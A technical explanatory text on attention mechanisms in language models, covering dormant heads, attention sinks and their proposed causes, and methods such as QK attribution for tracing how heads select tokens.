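The model relied on the head after the three trigger characters and on the MLP after the other 61. When the researchers set the MLP's output to zero, the model's predictions became nearly random after ordinary characters but remained much better than chance after triggers. When they set the head's output to zero instead, the model did worse than chance after triggers and as well as before everywhere else. The head therefore had to avoid interfering with the MLP's predictions after ordinary characters.

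Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B (2024) as a real example of this task. The head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. In the tokens "I", "'" and "m", for example, "m" attends to the apostrophe. The BOS token has the smallest value in this head and the apostrophe the largest, and the researchers compare the head to an if-else statement. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) traces how this head detects the previous apostrophe to the fastest rotations of the position encoding, and tentatively traces the fallback to slow ones.

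The Gemma head only partly resembles the Bigram-Backcopy head. Both attend to the previous token, but the Gemma head activates when that token scores above the threshold. In the artificial Bigram-Backcopy task, the current token activates the head, regardless of the previous token. The current token's query can do this by raising the previous token's score, lowering the BOS token's score, or both.

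### How a high score and a small value reinforce each other

The model had nearly solved the task within 1,000 steps, but the BOS token's score kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterward. To explain this, Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the MLP already gives the right probabilities after ordinary characters.

At an ordinary character, let the BOS token have a score of $\alpha$ and the other $M$ source tokens a score of 0. Suppose character $k$ has appeared $M_k$ times and would raise its own logit by $\xi_k$ if it had all the attention. If the BOS token would add $\beta_k$ to the same logit, the head adds

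$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta_k + M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha} + M}$$

Since the MLP's probabilities are already right, the head does harm whenever it adds different amounts to different logits. Take a text of 200 characters in which $k$ has appeared 20 times, with $\xi_k = 10$ and a BOS value of zero:

| BOS token's score | Added to $k$'s logit | Factor by which this multiplies $k$'s odds against a character that hasn't appeared |
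|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 1.01 |

Raising the BOS token's score therefore always helps, but by less and less. Once $\alpha$ is large, the error in the logits is roughly proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$. The loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error, so the training pressure on $\alpha$ is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$. A quantity that grows at this rate follows

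$$\alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

Ten times as much training adds only about 1.15 to the score, but the growth never stops.

Guo and colleagues proved that if the score stays fixed while training changes the BOS token's value, $\beta_k$ settles at a constant minus $e^{-\alpha} M_k \xi_k$. The second term exactly cancels what the head copies from the other tokens. The constant is the same for every character, so it doesn't change the predicted probabilities. In the example, the cancelling term is −1.35 when $\alpha$ is 5 and −0.009 when it is 10, so a higher score leaves less for the value to cancel. The rest of the value averages out during training. If it starts as 64 random numbers, it shrinks to about an eighth of its original length.

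The two changes reinforce each other, which Guo and colleagues call mutual reinforcement. A BOS token with a harmless value is a good place to put attention, so its score rises. When the token receives nearly all the attention, its value has to be harmless, because any other value would spoil the predictions.

The theorem doesn't prove that the score has to become high, because the value can cancel the other tokens' contributions at any score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and note that trained models end up with high scores anyway. This is probably because character counts vary across real texts, whereas the simplified model treats them as fixed. When the counts vary, one fixed value can't cancel the other tokens' contributions in every text, but a high score can still suppress them.

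Guo and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which can give every source token a weight of zero. The model learned the task without raising the BOS token's score or shrinking its value vector.

### Checks in language models

Guo and colleagues compared four numerical patterns across the theory, the small models and language models. They measured the fourth pattern, in the length of the BOS token's residual stream vector, in three-layer models because shallower ones didn't show it.

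| Pattern | Theory | Small models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default's lead in score grows with the logarithm of training time | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| The default's value shrinks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nearly all queries give the default the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The default's residual stream vector grows steadily in length | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |

The evidence on training comes from OLMo-7B (2024), whose developers published many versions saved during training. OLMo has no BOS token, so the first token of the text serves as the default position, often together with the first full stop. Two default positions with equal scores act like one with a score 0.69 higher. In layer 24, attention to these tokens rose early in training and then stayed between 90% and 100%. Their value vectors shrank mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and their lead in score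 over other tokens grew over the same period.

The third pattern bears most directly on whether the threshold is constant. Guo and colleagues added 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the end of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and recorded the scores from each added token. The scores for the first token and the full stop varied far less than those for the other words, so $b$ was close to constant in that layer. But this test used one short prompt, and a broader check of the training results used Wikipedia excerpts of only eight tokens, so neither shows whether the threshold stays nearly constant in long texts.

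The researchers also found heads in Llama 2 7B (2023) that are dormant only on some kinds of text. Head 25 in layer 16 attends mostly to default positions in Wikipedia articles but is active on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero greatly increased the model's error on code and barely changed it on Wikipedia. Head 28 in the same layer tended to be dormant on code and active on Wikipedia. Head 20 was dormant on some texts and active on others, but the researchers saw no difference between the two sources.

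Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) later looked for dormant heads more systematically in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and set a different selection of heads to zero for each question. On average, they could remove more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

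Comparing the length of a head's output with those of other heads in its layer was usually the best way to find inactive heads. Measuring attention to the first token missed more than 7% of them. A head can also be inactive because it attends to several tokens with tiny value vectors, or because all its value vectors are tiny.

Attention to the BOS token can also make a head look less useful than it is. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing any single head with high average BOS attention had little effect on MMLU scores in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. But MMLU wouldn't show the effect of removing a head that is active only on code. The induction heads studied in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gave the BOS token more than 60% of their attention on average, yet forcing one of them to attend only to the BOS token significantly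 reduced the activity of a neuron that regulates the model's confidence.

### Neurons that move the threshold

The threshold can also change with the context. A neuron in an earlier layer can change the query by adding a vector to the residual stream at the destination token. If the new query has a larger dot product with the BOS token's key but not with the other keys, $b$ rises and another token needs a higher score to switch the head on.

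*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* searched for neurons that switch a head off, calculating how much each neuron's output would raise the BOS token's score in a given head. The paper then tested the strongest candidate in layer 4 for head 0 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium. Removing the neuron's contribution from that head's input at tokens where the neuron was active made the head attend less to the BOS token and made its output vector longer. The paper also found neurons with the opposite effect.

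The test was necessary because the calculation covers only the BOS token's score. A neuron that raised every score by the same amount would also look like a good candidate, but it would not change the attention weights.

### What a frozen pattern leaves out

A dormant head's frozen attention pattern shows one large weight on the BOS token and a contribution close to zero. This is correct, but it makes the head look irrelevant to the output and doesn't show which tokens would have activated it.

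In the toy version of L1H5, the pattern frozen on "BOS red cat" gives "red" a weight of 0.02. If we then change "red" to "dog", the frozen head copies 2% of the value of "dog", while the real head copies 87%. The frozen pattern would have been the same if "cat" attended to other animals, other pets or another word that starts with "c". To find out which tokens it attends to, we need the scores that "cat" would give to tokens that aren't in the text, and the BOS token's score to compare them with.

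Freezing the attention patterns also hides the effect of whatever moved the threshold. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) removed heads in two ways, once with later attention patterns free to change and once with all patterns frozen. The results were similar, so changes in the later patterns apparently mattered little for what it measured. But a neuron that keeps a later head dormant acts on that head only through the query. If we remove the neuron with the patterns frozen, the head stays dormant, and the neuron appears to have no effect on it.

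## Whether normalization causes attention sinks

In most language models, many heads share a default position, usually the first token, and give it a large weight although its content is irrelevant to the text. Such a position is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

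A common explanation is that heads need attention sinks because their attention weights must sum to one. If that is right, sinks should disappear when the weights no longer have to sum to one, or when they still do but the head has another way to write nothing. Researchers have tested both predictions by training language models from scratch.

### How to measure a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, take the weight that a head gives the first token and average it over all $T$ destination tokens:

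$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{i,1}$$

Here $w_{i,1}$ is the weight that destination token $i$ gives the first token. A head has a sink if $\alpha$ is above 0.3, and the sink measure is the percentage of a model's heads that have one. For the models they trained, they used 100 texts of 64 tokens each. At that length, a head that spreads its attention evenly has an $\alpha$ of 0.07.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.3 is a judgement call, and the measure usually falls as texts get longer. The measure also leaves out the value vectors, so it can't distinguish a head that writes almost nothing from one that copies something useful from the first token.

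In LLaMA3-8B (2024), the measure was 99% on natural text and 91% on random tokens, so the sink hardly depends on the content of the text. The measure fell to zero when the text was a single repeated token. In models with this kind of position encoding, identical tokens at the start of a text all have the same residual stream vector as the first one. Each copy therefore works equally well as a sink, and the attention spreads over all of them.

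### Training without the constraint

Gu and colleagues then trained small LLaMA-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. In some models, they replaced the exponential with another positive function and left out the division by the row's sum. Without that division the weights need not add up to 1, so they divided the weights by their sum only when calculating the sink measure.

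| Function applied to each score | Division by the sum | Sink measure | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |

The most informative comparison is between the two sigmoid models, which differ only in whether they normalize the attention weights. Nearly a third of the heads had a sink with normalization, and almost none did without it. Because both models replace the exponential with a sigmoid, the exponential isn't what produces sinks.

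At 1 billion parameters, the sink measure was 45.11% for the softmax model and 2.46% for the unnormalized sigmoid model, with losses of 3.07 and 3.10 respectively. The two models differ both in the function applied to the scores and in whether the results are divided by their sum, so the evidence that division alone brings sinks back comes from the small models.

Normalization makes sinks useful, but it isn't enough by itself to produce them. In the small softmax model, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and they didn't appear at all with too little training data. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the sink measure from 18% to 41%, but an extreme penalty ruined the model and removed the sinks.

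It is less clear what a model loses without normalization. The sigmoid model was slightly better than the softmax model at the small size and slightly worse at the large one. In the comparison described earlier, Gao and colleagues found no difference at the training length but a much larger error without normalization on longer texts.

### A task that forces a sink

An experiment can show that training produces sinks, but not that a model without them would fail. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax model without sinks would fail at one artificial task, which simplifies the behavior of the heads that stay dormant until a trigger appears.

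Each text in the task starts with a BOS token and contains exactly one trigger token at a random position. Each token is a vector with three coordinates that mark whether it is the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token, and at least two more that hold random content, or zeros for the BOS token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the BOS token. It must output zero everywhere else. For the text BOS, $x$, $y$, trigger, $z$, the only nonzero output is at the fourth position, and it is the average of $x$, $y$ and the trigger.

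The theorem covers a model consisting of a single softmax head, without an MLP. The model's error is defined as its largest error at any position in any text. For texts of a fixed length, the theorem states that as this error approaches zero, the BOS token's weight must approach 1 at every position except the trigger, in all but a share of texts that also approaches zero.

The proof assumes the opposite, that accurate models can keep giving ordinary tokens some fixed share of attention at positions where the output must be zero. The BOS token can attend only to itself, and its output must be zero, so its value must be close to zero. If a single ordinary token $x$ follows it, the head's output there is roughly the weight of $x$ times its value, which must also be close to zero. In a longer text, $x$ shares attention with more tokens, so its weight can only be lower. So if the head gives $x$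 a substantial weight even in a long text, the value of $x$ must be almost zero.

The head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, so tokens whose values are almost zero contribute almost nothing to its output there. Among these tokens, there must be two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ clearly in just one content coordinate. Suppose each is placed between the BOS token and the same trigger. The correct outputs differ by half of $z - z'$, but the actual outputs can differ noticeably only along the direction of the trigger's value. With two or more content coordinates, we can always choose the pair so that $z - z'$ doesn't lie along that direction. The model then gets at least one of the two texts wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

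The head can't make the values of ordinary tokens small, because it needs them at the trigger, so at other positions it must make their weights small. Since the weights sum to one, the remaining weight goes to the BOS token.

ReLU attention has no such problem. Ran-Milo gives each source token the weight

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0,\, s_{i,j})}{i-1}$$

where $i$ is the destination's position (the BOS token's own row uses a divisor of 1). Let the score be 1 when the destination is the trigger and the source is any token except BOS, and 0 in all other cases. At the trigger, the head computes exactly the average, and elsewhere every weight is zero. It never attends to the BOS token.

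Trained models did the same. On 1,000 test texts of 16 tokens, a one-head softmax model gave almost all its attention to the BOS token at every position except the trigger. A ReLU model reached similar accuracy while giving BOS almost no attention at those positions. Guo and colleagues had earlier found the same difference in their Bigram-Backcopy models.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof requires only that the softmax weights add up to at least some fixed amount and that adding a source token never raises the weight of an existing one. The theorem therefore also applies to other normalized attention, such as the normalized sigmoid. This fits the pretraining results. Ran-Milo expects the argument to cover related tasks too, such as retrieving one marked token, but leaves open exactly which tasks it covers.

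The restriction to one head matters more. Two softmax heads can solve the task without a sink at any ordinary position. Both heads average all the tokens except BOS, but their values have opposite signs, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head attends to BOS instead and writes nothing, which leaves the first head's average as the output. Conerly and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in their two-head model. BOS still receives one head's attention, but only at the trigger, where the theorem doesn't require a sink.

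The theorem is also weaker for models with several layers of one head each. It guarantees only that, in at least one layer, at least one position other than the trigger and the BOS token puts nearly all its weight on the BOS token. When Ran-Milo trained a model with two layers of two heads, all four heads formed sinks. In a model with four layers of four heads, at least one head gave the BOS token almost no attention while others had strong sinks. Necessity alone doesn't explain these results, since two heads could have cancelled each other instead. Training seems to reach solutions that use a default position more easily than ones that rely on cancellation.

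A language model also doesn't need to be nearly perfect on every possible text, and it has MLPs that can correct a head's output. The theorem shows that the sum-to-one constraint can make a sink unavoidable, but not that it does in any particular head of a language model.

### Why the first token

The sum-to-one explanation does little to explain why the sink is usually the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so it receives its own value unchanged, while later tokens receive averages of their own and earlier tokens' values. Averages of unrelated vectors vary less from text to text than single vectors do. For example, an equal average of $n$ independent values has $1/n$ of their variance.

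They followed this difference through Llama 2 7B (2023), numbering layers and neurons from zero. In layer 1, the first token's unaveraged vector strongly activates a few "super neurons", their name for MLP neurons with unusually large weights. One of these, neuron 7890, writes mostly to a few dimensions of the residual stream. After the next normalization step, one dimension of the first token's vector is about 263 times as large as the average dimension. The token's key then points in a nearly fixed direction. In many heads the queries point the same way, so the first token gets a high score from almost every destination.

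Two interventions support this account. When Li and colleagues stopped the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink. It also became one when they exaggerated how far its attention output lay from the average output, but not when they only made the output vector longer. They measured variance with random first tokens, because a BOS token is the same in every text and its vector doesn't vary. Only the finding that the first token's vector is not an average carries over to ordinary use.

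This explanation describes how a position gets a high score, so it is compatible with the claim that heads use the position to write nothing. But it weakens one inference from the sigmoid experiments. Without the division, a head no longer has to place its attention somewhere, and later tokens also stop receiving averages, so those experiments can't separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues tried to separate them with a model that keeps the softmax but rescales each head's output to a standard size before $W_O$, a step they call head-wise RMSNorm. They trained 152-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens. Rescaling greatly reduced attention to the first token and lowered the validation loss from 2.781 to 2.742, averaged over four runs. An unnormalized sigmoid also reduced the sink but gave a higher loss than the ordinary softmax.

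The weights in the rescaled model still sum to one, so that constraint doesn't produce strong sinks in every architecture. But the result is consistent with the view that sinks let heads write nothing. Rescaling enlarges small outputs as well as shrinking large ones, so a head can no longer write a tiny vector by attending to a token with a tiny value. This makes a sink much less useful, whatever happens to the variance.

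GPT-2 produces the same result in a different way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies the 124-million-parameter version, in which each head adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to every query. The first layer's MLP turns the encoding of position 1 into a vector with huge values in three coordinates. The key matrices map these coordinates to a direction close to the query bias. The dot product of the bias and the first token's key is therefore large and the same for every destination, which gives the head the constant threshold described earlier.

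The researchers measured the average weight on the first position in layers 4 to 11 while they disabled parts of this circuit:

| Change to the model | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove the three coordinates from the keys | 0.367 |
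| Remove three random coordinates from the keys | 0.563 |

The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position, not the token there. Yet models that lack query biases, position encodings or MLPs also develop sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks meet some computational need, and that training produces them from whatever components are available. Their circuit explains how GPT-2 forms a sink, but they don't claim to know why the sink is useful.

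### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues, who described the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, propose that sinks are useful because they limit how much information passes between tokens. Every attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens. Over many layers and long texts, too much mixing can make the vectors so similar that the model can no longer distinguish the tokens.

They derive a bound on how strongly a small change in one token can affect another token's vector in the last layer. The bound is a sum over all the paths the change could take, and each path contributes in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. A path through three layers with a weight of 0.1 in each contributes 0.001, up to a constant. If a sink takes half the attention away from the text, each weight falls to 0.05 and the path contributes an eighth as much. The bound treats the attention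 weights as constants, as a frozen pattern does.

In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further without the BOS token. Removing the BOS token can also break a model in other ways, which weakens this evidence. In a small model they trained with the BOS token always first, removing it eliminated the sink but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

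The mixing account predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, and the researchers confirmed this in models of about 120 million parameters. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and common in those trained on longer texts, although the models had similar losses. But we would expect the same result if heads use the sink as a default position, because a default position needs a higher score in a longer text.

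They also expected larger models to have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family (2024), the sink measure at a stricter cutoff of 0.8 was 46% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% for 70 billion and 78% for 405 billion. Gu and colleagues, using a cutoff of 0.3, had found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families.

The idea that attention sinks limit mixing between tokens is compatible with the idea that normalization causes them. A head that writes nothing also mixes nothing, and a head whose weights could all be small would not need a sink to avoid writing or mixing.

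### Adding a constant to the denominator

The simplest way to let a softmax head write nothing is to add 1 to the shared denominator, a change known as softmax-1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights can now add up to less than one. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 they add up to 0.92, and for three scores of −5 they add up to only 0.02. The added 1 acts like a default position with a score of 0 and a value of zero. It also means that adding the same constant to every score changes the weights.

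Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, replace the 1 with a constant, $e^{b}$, that each head learns for itself. In their solvable model, several heads search a sequence for the one token that carries a signal, and the model averages their outputs. The ordinary softmax is generally not optimal there, because a redundant head can't reduce its output to zero and adds noise to the average.

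Gu and colleagues tested a method similar to softmax-1 in their small language models. They gave each head one extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, which adds a term to the denominator that can vary with the query. The sink measure for the first token fell from 18.18% to 0.00%, and the loss barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.72. But the surplus attention had moved to the extra key, which received an average weight above 0.3 in 73% of the heads.

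They then replaced the zero value with a fixed vector of increasing length:

| Length of the extra key's value | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

When attending to the extra key meant writing a long, irrelevant vector, the models went back to using the first token as a sink. This is some of the best evidence that heads use a sink to avoid writing anything, because the models all had the same normalization and the same extra key, and differed only in how harmful it was to attend to that key.

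### Gating the output

A gate leaves the softmax as it is and scales down the head's output afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the destination token:

$$\text{gated output} = W_O\left(\sigma(W_g\, x_{\text{dest}}) \odot \sum_j w_j v_j\right)$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the gate is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing, regardless of where it attends.

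They trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, with about 2.5 billion parameters active for each token. They report the average weight on the first token rather than the percentage of heads that Gu and colleagues used. Perplexity measures the error in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Gate | Average weight on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
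| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| On the output, one number per dimension | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the values, set by the source token | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

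The sink nearly vanished only when each head had its own gate and the destination token could close it. A gate on the values can't turn a head off at one destination while leaving it on at another. A gate that never goes below 0.5 can't turn a head off at all, and the sink barely changed with it. The attention weights still summed to one in all of these models, so normalization leads to strong sinks only if a head has no better way to output nothing.

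The gate on the values also reduced the largest activations in the residual stream from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention. Evidently, huge activations like those in Llama 2 can produce a sink but aren't required for one.

Removing sinks explains only part of the improvement in quality. The gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 gave nearly half the reduction in perplexity with almost no effect on the sink. Qiu and colleagues attribute that reduction to the nonlinear step that any such gate adds between $W_V$ and $W_O$. Using the same number of extra parameters for more query heads lowered the perplexity only to 5.953, so the extra parameters aren't the main reason for the improvement.

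The gates made the largest difference on texts beyond the training length. Qiu and colleagues trained models to handle 32,000 tokens, and at that length the gated model scored 79.8 on a long-context benchmark and the ungated one 79.5. They then stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest, without proof, that a sink depends on finely adjusted attention scores, which the stretching disturbs.

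Gates also affect how to interpret an attention pattern, because a gated head can put most of its attention on a content word and still write nothing. An analyst who freezes the head's attention pattern therefore has to record the gate as well.

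## Tracing softmax competition in trained language models

In a large model, a head's scores depend on the outputs of all earlier layers. To find out why a head attended to particular tokens, researchers trace its scores back to features, one prompt at a time.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph charts the steps behind one output. Its nodes are features active at particular tokens, and each edge shows how much one feature contributed to a later one. Anthropic's researchers got the features from transcoders, networks that replace the MLP layers and use only a few interpretable features at a time. They froze the attention patterns when they computed the contributions.

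Kamath and colleagues note that these graphs don't show why a head attended to a particular token. The graphs also don't show which heads carried an edge, because each edge sums the contributions of all the heads.

For many prompts, these omissions make a graph useless. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so the model evidently copied the name. But the graph doesn't show how the head selected that token, which is the interesting question.

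### Splitting a score into pairs of features

QK attribution answers part of that question. It starts by writing the residual stream at each token as a sum of features. Feature $i$ has a direction $f_i$, with strength $a_i$ at the destination token and $b_i$ at the source token. Since the score is a product of the two residual stream vectors with a matrix between them, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

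$$s = \sum_i \sum_m a_i\, b_m\, \frac{f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_m}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

If the destination feature has a strength of 2, the source feature has a strength of 3 and the fraction is 0.5, that pair adds 3 to the score. The terms, including error terms for whatever the features don't capture, add up exactly to the score, and an analyst can list them by size. In models with rotary position encoding, the matrix also changes with the distance between the tokens, so the formula needs an adjustment.

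An attention score often combines several independent matches. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends at "Aunt Mary", one match is between "Mary" at the destination and "token after Mary" at the source. Another is between the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at both tokens. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak.

Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation on the Aunt Sally text. They weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where it entered the keys of selected heads. They left the values intact, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts.

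This took changes to between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, later heads compensate by starting to attend to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Freezing therefore also hides how heads respond to one another.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

An analyst has to know which heads matter before applying QK attribution. This is hard in the original graphs because an edge can span many layers, and information can take many routes through them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route can go through any one head or skip the layer, so ten layers allow $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion.

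Kamath and colleagues avoided this by recording features at every layer with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual stream vector as a sum of a few features. Each edge then spans a single layer, and no chain of heads can hide inside it. The part of the edge that goes through attention is a sum over the heads in that layer, and each head's term is its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t \left(f_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h f_s\right) w^h$$

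Here $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the directions of the source and target features, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their strengths, and $w^h$ is the attention weight between their tokens. A head gets a high loading only if it attends to the source token and also turns the source feature into the target feature. With this method, the steps through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt that produced it.

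### Choosing an answer and checking a statement

In one prompt, Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered B. The older graph showed that features on the "B" token led to the output "B". Jermyn and colleagues had used multiple-choice questions to illustrate why attention patterns matter, since all the interesting logic lies in which option the model attends to.

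Head loadings pointed to a fairly small group of heads. QK attribution showed that "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B raised these heads' attention scores. Part of the increase came from a constant bias in the queries, which makes the heads favour correct answers in any context, and another part came from features at the destination that mark a multiple-choice question.

The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to the tokens of option A or option C. The model's answer changed to the option that received the feature. The heads evidently use this feature to select an option, but the experiment doesn't show how the model determined which option should have it. The graph suggested a combination of features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms hid the rest.

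The second case asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one. They found no clear evidence of that. Instead, two groups of heads compare the colour word directly with "banana":

| | Score for "banana" from "yellow" | Score for "banana" from "red" | What the heads write when they attend |
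|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raised | Lowered | "Plausible property" |
| Discordance heads | Lowered | Raised | "Discordant statement" |

The comparison happens in the attention scores. The features on "banana" that feed into the next step are mostly generic noun features, and they don't differ between the two prompts in a way that would explain the answer. An analysis that freezes the attention pattern therefore shows similar information moving through different heads, but not why the heads differ.

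In the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

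The same concordance heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", features for numbers spaced five apart raise the heads' score for "5" and lower it for "6". Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model computed the sum first.

### Why one position at a time is not enough

QK attribution explains one source token's score, but not the competition that turns scores into weights. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for every source token, including negative attributions. But they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so someone has to look through the attributions by hand.

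The gap remained a year later, when Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) presented a tool in *HeadVis* that uses the same attributions to examine heads. They note that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A higher than B. Toy models use such preferences to make one token block another, but the researchers don't know how often language models do. Because they had studied only single pairs of tokens, they wrote, any logic that depends on competition "would be invisible to us".

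Jermyn and colleagues had begun work on a method that learns matched query and key features, adds up the scores from all the matches and applies the softmax. It is trained to match the head's real attention pattern, so a wrong score for a competing key also counts as an error. They called this approach promising, but it was at an early stage.

### How GPT-2 avoids the repeated name

The name puzzle discussed under blocking, which researchers call indirect object identification, is the best-studied case of competition in a trained language model. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small (2019) should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified the heads involved.

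The heads work in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before.
2. Inhibition heads carry this information to "to", the last token, where it changes the queries of later heads.
3. Mover heads at "to" copy a name from the text, and the changed queries direct them to "Mary".

To see what the softmax contributes, suppose a mover head scores both names at 4 and the BOS token at 0, and the inhibition heads then lower John's score by 3.

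| Source token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 0.495 | 4 | 0.936 |
| John | 4 | 0.495 | 1 | 0.047 |
| BOS | 0 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.017 |

The attention weight on Mary nearly doubles although Mary's score hasn't changed. QK attribution for Mary would identify everything that contributes to that score of 4, but it would not show the inhibition heads.

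Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, measured the effect in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted the attention weight that mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) gives to the first mention of the repeated name from the weight it gives to the correct name. The difference is 1 when the head attends only to "Mary" and 0 when it attends equally to both.

They also split each inhibition head's OV matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. One or two of these interact far more strongly with the mover head than the rest do. Removing the strongest component from one inhibition head usually lowered the difference in attention by 7% to 14%, but doing this to head 7.3 alone had little effect. These effects are modest, but each comes from removing a single direction in one of four heads that do similar work.

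The researchers then replaced an inhibition head's whole output with one of these directions, scaled up or down, which was enough to switch the mover head's attention from one name to the other. The sign of the change determined whether the mover head attended to the first or second name in the text, regardless of which name was repeated. The inhibition heads therefore seem to send the position of the name to avoid rather than the name itself.

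Merullo and colleagues also tested whether this changes the model's answer by copying the contents of these directions from one prompt into a nearly identical one. The model's preference for the original name over the other fell by 97.5% on average, almost to zero, and its answer changed in 35% of cases. A baseline cited from earlier work gave −8% and 0%. A direction optimized specifically for the task gave 111.5% and 45.1%, so the directions found in the weights come fairly close to the best result achieved with a single direction.

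Longer lists are harder for this mechanism to handle. In another test, a prompt lists several objects and then repeats all but one, which the model has to name. The inhibition heads attend to all the repeated objects, each of which competes with the missing one.

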